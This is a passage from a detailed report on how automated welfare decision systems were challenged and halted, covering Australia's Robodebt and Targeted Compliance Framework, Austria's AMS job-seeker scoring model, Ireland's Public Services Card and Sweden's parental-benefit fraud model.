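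Not appealing also kept the cases out of public view, because the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions and an appeal to its second level would have made the cases public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that Social Services "was shielded from the adverse publicity" as a result. Other people with the same kind of debt had no way of knowing that a claimant had successfully challenged theirs.

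Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, kept raising the problem. One of his rulings reached Renée Leon, the new head of Human Services, early in 2018. She asked the chief lawyer, "Did we make an error?" The lawyer replied that the department had not.

A Federal Court judge later wrote that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing so that a court could settle the question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes this passage and cites the Royal Commission's finding that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions or bringing significant ones to senior officials.

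### The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation

Like the Dutch ombudsman, the Commonwealth Ombudsman can only make recommendations, but ministers would have found it hard to ignore a finding that averaging was unlawful. According to its *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), the office opened an investigation on 10 January 2017 after receiving many complaints, and asked Human Services for its legal advice.

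Social Services officials met the investigators on 16 January but did not mention the 2014 advice. They then obtained a new opinion from one of its authors, who argued that averaging could justify a debt as a last resort. The Royal Commission judged this second opinion wrong and found that pressure from an official had influenced it.

On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for the legal basis of averaging. A draft reply included both the 2014 legal advice and the new advice, but the department sent only the new advice. The Ombudsman's staff already had a 2015 ministerial brief from Human Services that mentioned a need for legislation, so they asked again. On 1 March, Social Services sent the 2014 advice too, and said that Human Services had since adjusted its plans to meet the concerns. This was false, and Social Services withheld the instructions given to the lawyers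 for the 2014 advice, which would have shown that.

The investigators therefore had two conflicting opinions and an untrue reason for preferring the newer one. They also let Human Services play a large part in drafting their report. Jason McNamara, a former senior official there, admitted at the inquiry that he had tried to influence the Ombudsman, and InDaily's *Robodebt officials 'co-wrote' Ombudsman's report* (2022) reported evidence that senior figures in the department "effectively co-wrote" the text. Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, added a letter stating that the scheme complied with the law, without having checked whether it did.

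The Ombudsman's office published a report in April 2017 that found flaws in how the scheme worked but did not call averaging unlawful. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, left out concerns about legality. He did not commission outside legal advice or recommend that the departments get it. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the report's silence and lack of clarity "gave the scheme a veneer of legitimacy".

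The Ombudsman's investigation might have ended Robodebt, but it made the scheme easier to continue. Both departments used the report to defend the scheme for the next two years. In 2026, even the anti-corruption commission wrote that the Ombudsman had found the scheme lawful, and that the scheme resumed full operation after the report.

The two departments seriously misled the Ombudsman, and the Royal Commission held that they had thwarted one of the best chances to end the scheme. But the Ombudsman seems to share some of the blame. By March 2017 the office had the 2014 advice and knew that Human Services was still averaging. It could have asked an outside lawyer whether the current calculation was lawful, without first proving that anyone had lied.

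Something similar happened in 2019, when a follow-up report by the next Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, contained a draft section on legality. Leon wrote to him on 8 March that the legal position was "not uncertain", and five days later he agreed to remove the section. On 27 March, government lawyers gave her draft advice that suggested otherwise. Manthorpe had not yet sent her the final text, but she did not correct what she had told him.

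### The corruption findings of 2026

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which investigates serious corruption in the federal public service. In conclusions published in March 2026, the NACC found that Serena Wilson, a former deputy head of Social Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It based this finding on her leaving the 2014 advice out of the first reply and on statements in the second that she knew were misleading.

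It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell, a former manager at Human Services, for misleading Social Services officials in 2015 while the cabinet proposal was being prepared. It cleared the other four, who were Campbell, two other former officials and Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister.

Neither Wilson nor Withnell will face prosecution based on these findings. The commission decides on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and cannot admit key admissions made to the commission. The findings came nine years after the Ombudsman's report and more than six years after averaging ended.

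### How two lawsuits ended averaging

On 4 February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Five days later, Human Services recalculated it. The Royal Commission found that the government's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging. A court has less to decide when the department has withdrawn the debt.

The case nevertheless forced the department to get proper legal advice. In its draft of 27 March, the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law office, concluded that Masterton had a good chance of winning. It suggested asking a senior barrister, possibly the Solicitor-General, about the scheme as a whole. Officials took five months to prepare and deliver that request.

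Deanna Amato, a local government employee represented by Victoria Legal Aid, had brought a second case on 6 June. Centrelink had raised a debt of A$2,754 against her by averaging her income and sent the letters to an old address. InnovationAus reported that she learned of the debt when the government took her tax refund of A$1,709. Centrelink cancelled the debt in September, but she continued the case.

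On 24 September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with social security law. In October another barrister advised that the government had no properly arguable defence against Amato. Leon did not tell the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, about the Solicitor-General's opinion until 29 October. According to Robert's diary, he instructed her on 8 November to stop using the tax data to raise debts. On 19 November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaging.

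The judge made orders eight days later, on 27 November, with the agreement of both sides. The government had conceded by letter on 25 November, a week or so before the hearing. Victoria Legal Aid's *'I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice'* (2019) reports that the government conceded that its averaging, the penalty and the seizure of the refund were all unlawful. The orders described the conclusion that Amato owed a debt as "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", according to Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*.

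No court ordered the government to stop Robodebt. Formally, the government withdrew the scheme on a minister's instruction, and the court's orders concerned only one woman's debt. But the lawsuits were decisive, because a judge was about to rule and the government's own lawyers expected it to lose. The tribunal had reached the same legal conclusion in March 2017, but at that point the department could accept the loss of one debt and continue pursuing the rest.

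Averaging ended about five years after the first legal warning and 32 months after the tribunal's ruling of March 2017. Even after the Solicitor-General's opinion, 45 days passed before the minister gave the instruction. The government closed the rest of the scheme on 30 June 2020.

### The people affected and the money

The scheme recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. The government later cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected on them.

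A class action began on the day of Robert's announcement, too late to have caused the halt. It covered some 648,000 people, more than had paid. In 2021, the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million. This sum included legal costs and was for interest, on top of the refunds, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. In September 2025, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland announced that the government would pay a further A$475 million to settle an appeal in the class action.

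Robodebt also lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion, but the Royal Commission put the actual savings at A$406 million and the cost of running and unwinding the scheme at A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million before the 2025 settlement.

### What agencies now owe the Ombudsman

The Parliament of Australia's *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025* (2025) took effect on 15 February 2025 and also applies to investigations that were already open. With some changes in practice, it alters the relationship in several ways:

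- Agency heads must ensure that their agencies use their "best endeavours" to assist the Ombudsman, and every officer has the same duty personally. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS* warns that a breach may lead to disciplinary sanctions. It expects staff to hand over relevant information even if the Ombudsman did not specifically ask for it.
- Investigators may search and copy an agency's electronic records remotely after giving written notice, unless the Attorney-General has certified that particular records are off limits.
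- An agency head who does not give reasonable help with remote access commits an offence, except where that help would put the security of the records or the system at unacceptable risk. The maximum fine is only a few thousand dollars.
- The people or divisions under investigation should no longer lead or oversee their agency's reply, and the Ombudsman's investigators must log their communications with the agency.

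Remote access would probably have mattered most in 2017, because investigators could have looked for the lawyers' instructions themselves. The Ombudsman still cannot order an agency to stop using a system, and the act does not require the office to take a position on whether a scheme is lawful.

The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. Departments can still resist tribunal decisions. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated debts using apportionment, a different method of spreading income. In October the department announced it would review the affected debts according to its own reading of the law.

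The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to monitor and audit them. The Australian Government accepted both recommendations, but its *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed them as unfinished that November. When the corruption findings appeared in March 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

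## Australia's job-seeker penalties: paused by the department's head, partly resumed in 2026

While the Royal Commission was investigating Robodebt, another automated system was unlawfully cutting off welfare payments in Australia. It enforced the Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), a set of penalties for unemployed people who miss compulsory tasks. In July 2024 the head of the responsible department began halting the penalties without a court order, one legal provision at a time. The same computer system kept applying the others. Two of the halted penalties returned on 26 October 2026.

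### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

People on unemployment benefits usually have to agree to a job plan, apply for jobs and attend appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for these rules. It pays outside organisations, known as providers, to help people find work and to record when people don't meet the requirements. Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, pays the benefits and decides whether to reduce or cancel them.

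The framework dates from July 2018. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes its three zones. Everyone starts in the Green Zone. Someone who misses a requirement without a valid reason gets a demerit point and moves to the Warning Zone. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person to check that the requirements are suitable. After five, a Services Australia officer makes a similar check. If the officer decides that the person cannot meet the requirements, the demerits reset to zero. Otherwise the person enters the Penalty Zone.

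There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, the person loses the payment for four weeks and must apply for it again. An officer decided whether the person had an excuse for the third failure and, if not, recorded the failure in the computer system, which then cancelled the payment automatically. The automation was rule-based and used no machine learning.

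A person in any zone can also lose the payment through a shorter process. After a failure, the provider or the software can suspend the payment and set a "reconnection requirement", a task the person must complete to have the withheld money released in full. If they have not completed it within four weeks, they can lose the payment altogether under a different section of the law.

### "Must" becomes "may"

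In April 2022 parliament changed "must" to "may" in section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act, which governs the Penalty Zone. Until then, the department's secretary (its permanent head) had to reduce or cancel the payment of anyone who had persistently failed to meet requirements and had no reasonable excuse. From 8 April 2022, even when a person had no excuse, officials using this power had to decide whether cancellation was the right response to the failure. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

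Nobody changed the software. Officers kept recording failures without considering the new question, and the computer kept cancelling payments immediately. The Ombudsman acknowledges in its guidance that Australian courts have not settled whether a human must personally exercise every discretion in a statute. That uncertainty did not help the department, because neither a person nor a program had exercised this discretion.

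DEWR had meant the amendment to match existing practice. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording implied. Services Australia noticed the missing "must" when it saw a draft of the bill in April 2021, and called it "critically important" to meet to discuss the changes. The agencies met four days later. DEWR repeated that it expected no change to any process, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

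Routine checks did not catch the mistake either. DEWR tested its software against its own business rules, and the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had checked the software against the act. Services Australia's quality checkers looked for decisions that broke the law, but they too believed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

Between April 2022 and July 2024 the two agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of that group but 16 per cent of those using the employment service, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

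### Ten months from warning to pause

Outside lawyers advising DEWR on a separate matter spotted the problem in September 2023, two months after the Royal Commission published its report. DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice and received a draft in March 2024. On 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning, the secretary, Natalie James, paused cancellations under section 42AF(2). The final advice arrived that September.

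The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, made this delay one of his main findings. He left open whether DEWR should have paused in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. But he thought the draft advice of March 2024 was reason enough to act, and criticised the department for leaving job seekers to bear the risk while it sought certainty.

His standard seems right because an unnecessary pause would have done much less harm than continuing unlawfully. It would have left DEWR without a rarely used penalty for a few months, whereas if the lawyers were right, each further cancellation unlawfully took four weeks' income from someone already below the poverty line. At the average rate for the whole period, about 37 cancellations a month, a pause in March would have prevented more than 100.

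Still, ten months was far shorter than the five years it had taken with Robodebt. James also acted before she had final advice, and no lawsuit forced her to.

### The secretary's power and the Ombudsman's

James could stop the cancellations without a new law because they were legally her decisions. Section 6A of the act lets the secretary arrange for computer programs to make social security decisions, and treats each result as the secretary's decision. Staff held the cancellations back manually, and DEWR told the Ombudsman in 2025 that they were still doing so.

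She could also decide how much to stop and whom to tell. DEWR did not announce the July pause. Its officials briefed the Ombudsman's office on 27 November 2024, and a data release mentioned the pause the next day. James wrote to the Ombudsman on 4 December, five months after her decision. Two days later the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which campaigns on poverty, complained to him about possibly unlawful cancellations. The Ombudsman announced an investigation in February 2025, and later that month James told a Senate committee that the problem might have affected 964 people.

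The delay left many people misinformed. In February 2025 Services Australia was still warning job seekers by letter that another failure could end their payment, seven months after James paused that penalty. DEWR did not update its guidelines for providers until June.

In August 2025, Anderson recommended that the secretary not resume cancellations under section 42AF(2) until she was satisfied that they would comply with the law. He could not order this, but DEWR accepted all seven of his recommendations. In DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025), James made a broader commitment not to resume any payment reductions or cancellations under the framework until it could be "clearly demonstrated" that the process complied with the law. Under both the recommendation and the commitment, the secretary decides when the condition has been met.

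### A pause that covered too little

The July pause applied only to Penalty Zone cancellations. Cancellations under section 42AM, for failing to reconnect within four weeks, continued until James paused them on 24 September 2024. The Ombudsman counted 45 more people whose payments the system wrongly cancelled under that section after the July pause. In late September, DEWR also found that the software had been counting the four weeks from the wrong notice, which gave people two fewer days to respond.

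The full effect of section 42AM was probably much larger. In a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre and four other groups (2026) put cancellations under the reconnection rule at more than 80,000 in a single year before the pause. Section 42AF(2) had led to 985 cancellations in 27 months. The first pause therefore stopped the rarer kind of cancellation, while the far more common kind continued for another twelve weeks.

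Economic Justice Australia, which represents community legal centres, estimates that the government illegally cancelled the payments of about 310,000 people. Some of them may not have lost money they needed. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, published in December 2025, DEWR proposes to check whether people who seek compensation had found a job, earned too much to qualify or moved to another benefit. But the estimate shows that the 964 people in the first group can be a misleading measure of the problem's size.

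James added pauses as lawyers and auditors reviewed the framework. By July 2025 she had halted all the reductions and cancellations in the table.

| Penalty | Section of the act | Date of pause | Position since 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for persistent failures | 42AF(2)(d) | 4 July 2024 | Paused |
| Cancellation for not reconnecting within four weeks | 42AM | 24 September 2024 | Resumed |
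| Cancellation and a non-payment period for leaving or losing a job through one's own conduct | 42AH | 5 March 2025 | Paused |
| Reduction for persistent failures | 42AF(2)(c) | 6 March 2025 | Paused |
| Cancellation for refusing suitable work | 42AG(1)(b) | 5 July 2025 | Paused |

DEWR also paused suspensions for refusing suitable work, but kept ordinary suspensions, by far the most common penalty. In 2023–24, providers suspended payments 1,373,295 times, affecting 734,220 people. Only 6,895 people had a payment reduced or cancelled as a financial penalty. ACOSS (2025) put the number of suspensions at one million in the year to December 2025, when every reduction and cancellation in the table was on hold.

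The headline of AAP's mid-2026 report, *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*, suggested that the whole system had stopped, but job seekers could still have their payments suspended after it was published.

### What the auditors found and what parliament had asked for

DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte to compare the software with the framework's policies and business rules. Deloitte finished in June 2025 and found the system increasingly unstable and prone to unintended results. It could not give assurance about the integrity or appropriateness of the system's decisions. The software's logic did not match the policy or the intent of the legislation.

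In April 2020, DEWR's IT staff found that the system was keeping people in the Penalty Zone for too long, and in 2021 they found a related error. The two errors affected 1,165 people. The fixes introduced another error, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. Pausing penalties provision by provision depended on faults in one penalty not affecting the others, and these errors make it hard to be confident of that.

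Parliament had tried to provide a safeguard in the 2022 act that changed "must" to "may". The act also required the secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on fairness, human rights, transparency, bias, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. Stuart Robert, the minister who had stopped Robodebt's averaging, promised the framework to assure people that officials would run those services ethically.

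DEWR drafted the rules in 2022 and 2023 but delayed making them after the Royal Commission's report, so that they would be consistent with a planned government-wide approach to automated decisions. The Ombudsman called this reason understandable but found the delay unreasonable, because the secretary could have made the rules and revised them later. Parliament had set no deadline. In October 2026, four and a half years after the requirement took effect, DEWR was still considering comments on a draft.

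### The second Ombudsman's report

Anderson's second report, in December 2025, covered compensation and the decisions that had brought people into the Penalty Zone. DEWR had reviewed all 985 cancellations and decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an officer had exercised the discretion properly. It found enough information in its own records to recommend compensation for 603 people, and asked the other 361 for more information.

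Only 54 of them replied with information, and 37 of those succeeded. A second look at the records added 11 more. By 1 December, 604 people had received a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445. Nobody had applied for the further compensation available for losses such as late fees or borrowing costs.

The Ombudsman called this approach neither fair nor reasonable. Because of a government error, people had to find evidence about events up to three years earlier, and DEWR's first letter did not say when it had cancelled the payment. More than two-thirds of those who sent information received a recommendation for compensation, so the low response does not show that the remaining 307 people had no claim.

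The report also cast doubt on the information entering the system. Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures in the Penalty Zone between April 2022 and July 2024 and rejected 27 per cent of them after speaking to the job seeker. Many people had been ill or had confused the date or place of an appointment. In three months of 2024, its officers also found that 51 per cent of the people they assessed could not meet the requirements in their job plans. Software that followed the law would still have wrongly penalised many people on the basis of such records.

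People in the Penalty Zone faced immediate, automatic suspension after a recorded failure, while everyone else had five business days to explain or reconnect. The Ombudsman recommended that the agencies review this and ideally give everyone the five days. Services Australia did not accept this recommendation, because DEWR was responsible for suspension policy. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) accepted the recommendations "as they pertain to the department".

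### Full halt or partial halt

Welfare groups wanted a much wider halt from the start. In December 2024, ACOSS called on the government to halt all suspensions and cancellations until it could guarantee people's legal and human rights, and to commission an independent legal review. After the pauses of March 2025, when DEWR disclosed failures affecting more than 10,000 people, ACOSS (2025) demanded that the government remove the whole framework.

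Deloitte's findings strengthened the case for a full halt because they raised doubts about the system's decisions as a whole, including suspensions. A suspension is supposed to be temporary, but a person without savings can miss a rent payment before the money arrives.

DEWR says it pauses a provision when it has reason to think the system is not applying that provision lawfully or rigorously enough. Simon Duggan, who succeeded James, explained the staged return in August 2026 in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. He said the department has a responsibility to run its systems within the law as parliament enacted it. He also argued that the work helps people find jobs and protects the integrity of employment services.

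This is a good answer to the demand for abolition, because Parliament created the framework and an official who refused indefinitely to apply it would be overriding the legislature. It is a weaker answer to the demand for a temporary halt. James had stopped five kinds of reduction and cancellation without repealing anything, and DEWR had shown that it could pause one kind of suspension as well. It could have stopped the rest during the reviews, though it would then have had little immediate means of enforcing appointments and job searches.

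### What came back in October 2026

On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks and suspensions for refusing suitable work. Beforehand, it deleted all recorded mutual obligation failures (missed requirements) and lifted every active suspension, so that nobody would face the resumed penalties because of an old record. DEWR lists several other changes:

- The software now uses the correct dates to calculate the four weeks, and DEWR has repaired the notices that tell people what they must do.
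- A provider must declare that it is satisfied a person refused suitable work before it suspends the payment.
- Provider staff must complete training before they can use the compliance functions.
- A new assurance team monitors the system.

People now have five business days to give a valid reason or re-engage before a suspension takes effect. This appears to give people in the Penalty Zone the time the Ombudsman recommended.

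None of the listed changes requires an official to consider a person's circumstances before their payment is cancelled because they missed the four-week deadline. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, objects that payments can once again end without human oversight. DEWR's plans for more human decision-making concern the provisions still on hold. In December 2025, the government set aside A$44 million to repair the system, largely to pay for human decision-makers, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

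The five groups behind the October statement all belong to DEWR's reference group on the framework. They said that the department had not answered their questions about whether the framework, including its suspensions, was lawful, and that people routinely waited more than three hours on the phone for help with unfair penalties. ACOSS objected that the penalties were returning before the Digital Protections Framework was in place. The groups could advise the secretary but had no power to delay the restart.

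The Ombudsman's recommendation against resuming cancellations did not prevent the restart either, because it covered only section 42AF(2). James's 2025 promise did cover the reconnection rule, and Duggan made the restart depend on successful testing and assurance work. DEWR expects the remaining penalties to return in early 2027, once Duggan is satisfied that they will operate lawfully.

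## Austria and Sweden: what happens when a data protection authority steps in

In Australia, the ministers and officials in charge of the debt and penalty systems also halted them. European Union law lets an outside regulator order a halt. Article 58 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, allows a data protection authority to demand information from any organisation that handles personal data and to correct breaches of the rules. The mildest measure is a warning, and one of the strongest is "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". Processing means almost anything an organisation does with personal data, including storing it, so a ban can prevent a scoring model from using the data it needs to score people.

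A data protection authority's power to impose bans also covers government agencies. A member state may exempt its public bodies from fines but not from bans. The authorities do not supervise courts acting as courts, and a separate directive covers police work. An authority can open a case on its own initiative, so it does not need a claimant who can prove a personal stake. Neither of the writers in the SyRI case could prove one.

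An agency that receives a ban can challenge it in court. National law sets the route and determines whether the ban applies during the appeal. A Swedish agency has three weeks from the date of the decision to send a written appeal to IMY, the country's data protection authority, which forwards it to the administrative court in Stockholm, according to the instructions in IMY's 2025 decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*. In Austria, the Federal Administrative Court hears the appeal and can annul the ban. The losing side, which may be the regulator, can then appeal on points of law to Austria's highest administrative court.

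Austria's regulator banned a model for sorting job seekers in 2020. The regulator lost in court five years later, but the project never resumed. Sweden's regulator only sent a list of questions about a fraud-detection model, and the agency responsible withdrew the model before replying.

### How the Austrian model sorted job seekers

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began work in 2016 on a model to estimate each job seeker's chances of finding work. Its official name was Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), but most people knew it as the AMS algorithm. The highest administrative court, Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), describes how it worked. The model calculated the probability that a person would be employed for a certain number of days within a certain future period. It took account of:

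- age group, gender and the group of countries the person came from
- education, occupation and previous career
- health impairments and care duties
- the regional labour market and how long the AMS had been handling the case.

The calculation was a regression, a standard statistical technique that estimates from past records how much each trait raises or lowers the chance of a job. The weights therefore came from data, unlike Robodebt's formula, which officials wrote by hand. But in *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, a news agency report on VOL.AT, Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, distinguishes these "regression calculations" from AI.

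The score put each person in a group with high, medium or low chances. According to *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, the AMS would try to place people with high chances quickly and give the medium group intensive support from its whole range of services. People with low chances would keep access to 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures but lose access to expensive specialised training.

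The AMS wanted to spend its money more efficiently, presumably by concentrating it on the people it would help most. But a woman and a man with otherwise identical records could receive different scores. If employers had been reluctant to hire people with care duties, the model would score those people as less likely to find work, and the AMS might then refuse them its most expensive training.

The model also had no information on motivation, debt, addiction or housing, and the highest of its three education levels was a high school diploma. AMS advisers were supposed to fill these gaps in an interview. They would discuss the score with the job seeker, record any disagreement and make the final decision on which group the person belonged in.

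### The ban and its legal ground

The data protection authority opened a review on its own initiative on 10 March 2020. The AMS supplied detailed documents on 11 August, and five days later the authority banned the use of personal data for AMAS. The ban was to take effect on 1 January 2021, the day all advisers would have had to start using the model. It would not apply if a suitable legal basis existed by then, which gave parliament four and a half months to create one.

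The data protection authority's main objection was that no law clearly allowed the profiling. Austrian data protection law requires a public authority to have a sufficiently specific statutory basis for using personal data, but the provisions the AMS relied on set out its goals and tasks in general terms. In the data protection authority's view, combining the data into a score created new information about a person, an "informational added value", and the statute had to mention this explicitly.

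The authority also relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, which in principle forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The AMS's guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but the authority replied that internal guidelines gave job seekers no enforceable protection and that some advisers might simply adopt the score.

The ban therefore did not depend on any finding that AMAS was inaccurate or discriminated against women. The Polish judgment was also based on the form of the law. A regulator can check a statute in a few months and before a system goes live, whereas a study of discrimination needs data and often a running system. But a court may overturn a ban based on the statute if it reads the statute differently.

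### Five years in court

On 18 December 2020, two weeks before the data protection authority's ban was due to take effect, the Federal Administrative Court annulled it entirely. The court held that the statute governing the employment service (AMS) listed the data the AMS could use and the tasks it could use them for, and that a score added nothing legally new because a person assessing the case would weigh the same facts. It also held that Article 22 of the GDPR applied only where no human was involved, and that here advisers made the decision. The German news site Netzpolitik, in *Automatisierte Entscheidungen*, reported that the AMS could introduce the system nationwide from the spring.

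The regulator appealed, and the highest administrative court decided the case on 21 December 2023, after waiting for the EU's Court of Justice to rule on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends the score to a bank, which decides whether to lend. A poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. On 7 December 2023 the EU judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank's action depended decisively on it. Otherwise, they reasoned, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another formally make the decision.

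The Austrian judges then rejected the regulator's main argument and accepted part of its second. They classified the AMS's advice to job seekers as private-law activity, so the stricter Austrian rule for public authorities did not apply. They found that the GDPR itself requires a statute to describe the public task clearly, but not each kind of data processing. The employment statute met that requirement, and the judges considered helping people into work important enough to justify using health data.

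The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held, however, that an adviser's final say did not settle whether Article 22 applied. Even if training kept advisers from accepting scores unquestioningly, the score could still be decisive. The lower court had never established how much weight advisers would give it compared with everything else they knew. If the score was decisive, AMAS was unlawful without a specific legal exception, and the judges saw none in the employment statute. They sent the case back for a hearing.

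The case now turned on how advisers would use the score. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again. According to PPC Land, it relied on several features of the design:

- Advisers always interviewed the job seeker before assessing their chances.
- They had permission, and in some cases a duty, to depart from the score, and the software could not overwrite their corrections.
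- Each office had a specialist who could check implausible scores.
- The AMS monitored how often advisers made changes, so that it could intervene if they routinely accepted the results.

The regulator had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The court saw no sign that AMS advisers would do so, given their instructions.

This was a prediction about a system that had only been through a pilot. Polish clerks also had the right to change a profile but hardly ever used it. The Austrian plan was better, above all because managers would have monitored the corrections. But monitoring can only reveal a problem after people have started receiving the wrong help. Under the judgment, an agency with good instructions and training can also satisfy Article 22 before anyone knows whether its staff will use their discretion to override the system.

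### A victory without a system

The AMAS pilot began at the end of 2018, but compulsory nationwide use never started. Kopf said after the 2025 judgment that the AMS would not revive the project because too much time had passed.

By then, little was left to revive. Kopf said that the ban also covered stored data, so the AMS had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, and that this destroyed almost all the value of an innovation worth about €2.5 million. PPC Land's claim that the voluntary pilot continued until the courts had clarified the law is hard to reconcile with his account, but Kopf is in a better position to know. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a summary by an EU agency that studies working conditions, concludes that the judgment supports the tool's "continued use", although the tool was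 not in use at the time.

Kopf's complaint is reasonable, because the AMS won the legal argument but still lost its project, and nobody compensated it for the years in between. Yet the agency seems to have had some choice about when to delete its data. The ban, as the highest court quotes it, applied only from 1 January 2021, and the lower court annulled it before then. If the AMS had kept its data until December, it could apparently have gone ahead, although the regulator's appeal would have made a nationwide launch risky.

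The regulator therefore had the most effect by acting early. If it had waited until advisers were using AMAS across the country, the AMS would have had a working system to defend and a strong reason to keep it running during the appeal. After the 2025 judgment, the regulator could still bring an extraordinary appeal without the lower court's permission, but with AMAS gone, it could gain only a clearer rule for later systems.

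Ireland's Data Protection Commission issued a similar conditional order in June 2025 over the Public Services Card, which people need for many welfare payments. The Department of Social Protection was using software to compare applicants' photographs and detect people who registered twice. The commission fined the department €550,000 and told it to stop the facial matching within nine months unless it could identify a valid legal basis. That period ended in March 2026, and it is unclear whether the matching has stopped. In April, The Irish Times' *Public Services Card to be used as ID for banks* (2026) reported on a plan to let banks accept the card as identification. By September, holders could choose to add their date of birth and use the card as official ID, according to The Irish Times' *Changes to Public Services Card will create ‘de facto’ national ID card* (2026). Heather's *Changes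 to Ireland’s public services cards ignite debate over national ID* (2026) reports that these changes revived the argument over biometric data and over whether the card is truly optional.

### Sweden's fraud model and three years of refusals

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, pays a temporary parental benefit to people who stay home from work with a sick child. In 2013 it introduced a machine learning model that gave applicants a risk score, and a high enough score automatically triggered an investigation. The agency could delay payment while it investigated, and some parents were left without money for basic needs, according to Lighthouse Reports (2024), a nonprofit newsroom that examined the model with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet.

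Official bodies had raised concerns long before the journalists published, but Försäkringskassan kept using the model. In 2016 a government committee on privacy described the practice as "citizen profiling". In 2018 the ISF, the inspectorate that supervises Swedish social insurance, found that the model did not treat applicants equally. Försäkringskassan rejected the finding and questioned the inspectorate's method. In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal.

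The journalists first asked for information in October 2021. The agency refused, and over the next three years it turned down nearly all of their dozens of requests. It would not say how many people the model had flagged or whether the training data came from random samples, because fraudsters might use the answers to escape detection. When the journalists eventually tested the agency by asking for figures it had already published in its annual reports, it replied that they were confidential.

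The journalists got round these refusals by asking the ISF for the data behind its 2018 report. The ISF released the dataset, which Försäkringskassan had refused to share.

### What the journalists measured

Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes an analysis of data on 6,129 people whose applications the agency had investigated in 2017, including whether investigators found a mistake. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The random sample made the study possible because it showed how often each group of applicants made mistakes, regardless of the model's predictions. The journalists could then compare the model's choices with those actual rates.

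The table shows how many times more often the model selected people in the first group, how many times more often it flagged people in that group who had made no mistake, and which group's flags more often proved correct.

| Groups compared | Selected more often | Wrongly flagged more often | Flags more often correct for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | More than 1.5 times | More than 1.7 times | Men (1.08 times) |
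| Foreign and Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 times | 2.4 times | Foreign background (1.20 times) |
| Without and with a degree | 3.31 times | More than 3 times | Without a degree (1.19 times) |
| Below and above median income | 2.97 times | More than 3 times | Below median income (1.09 times) |

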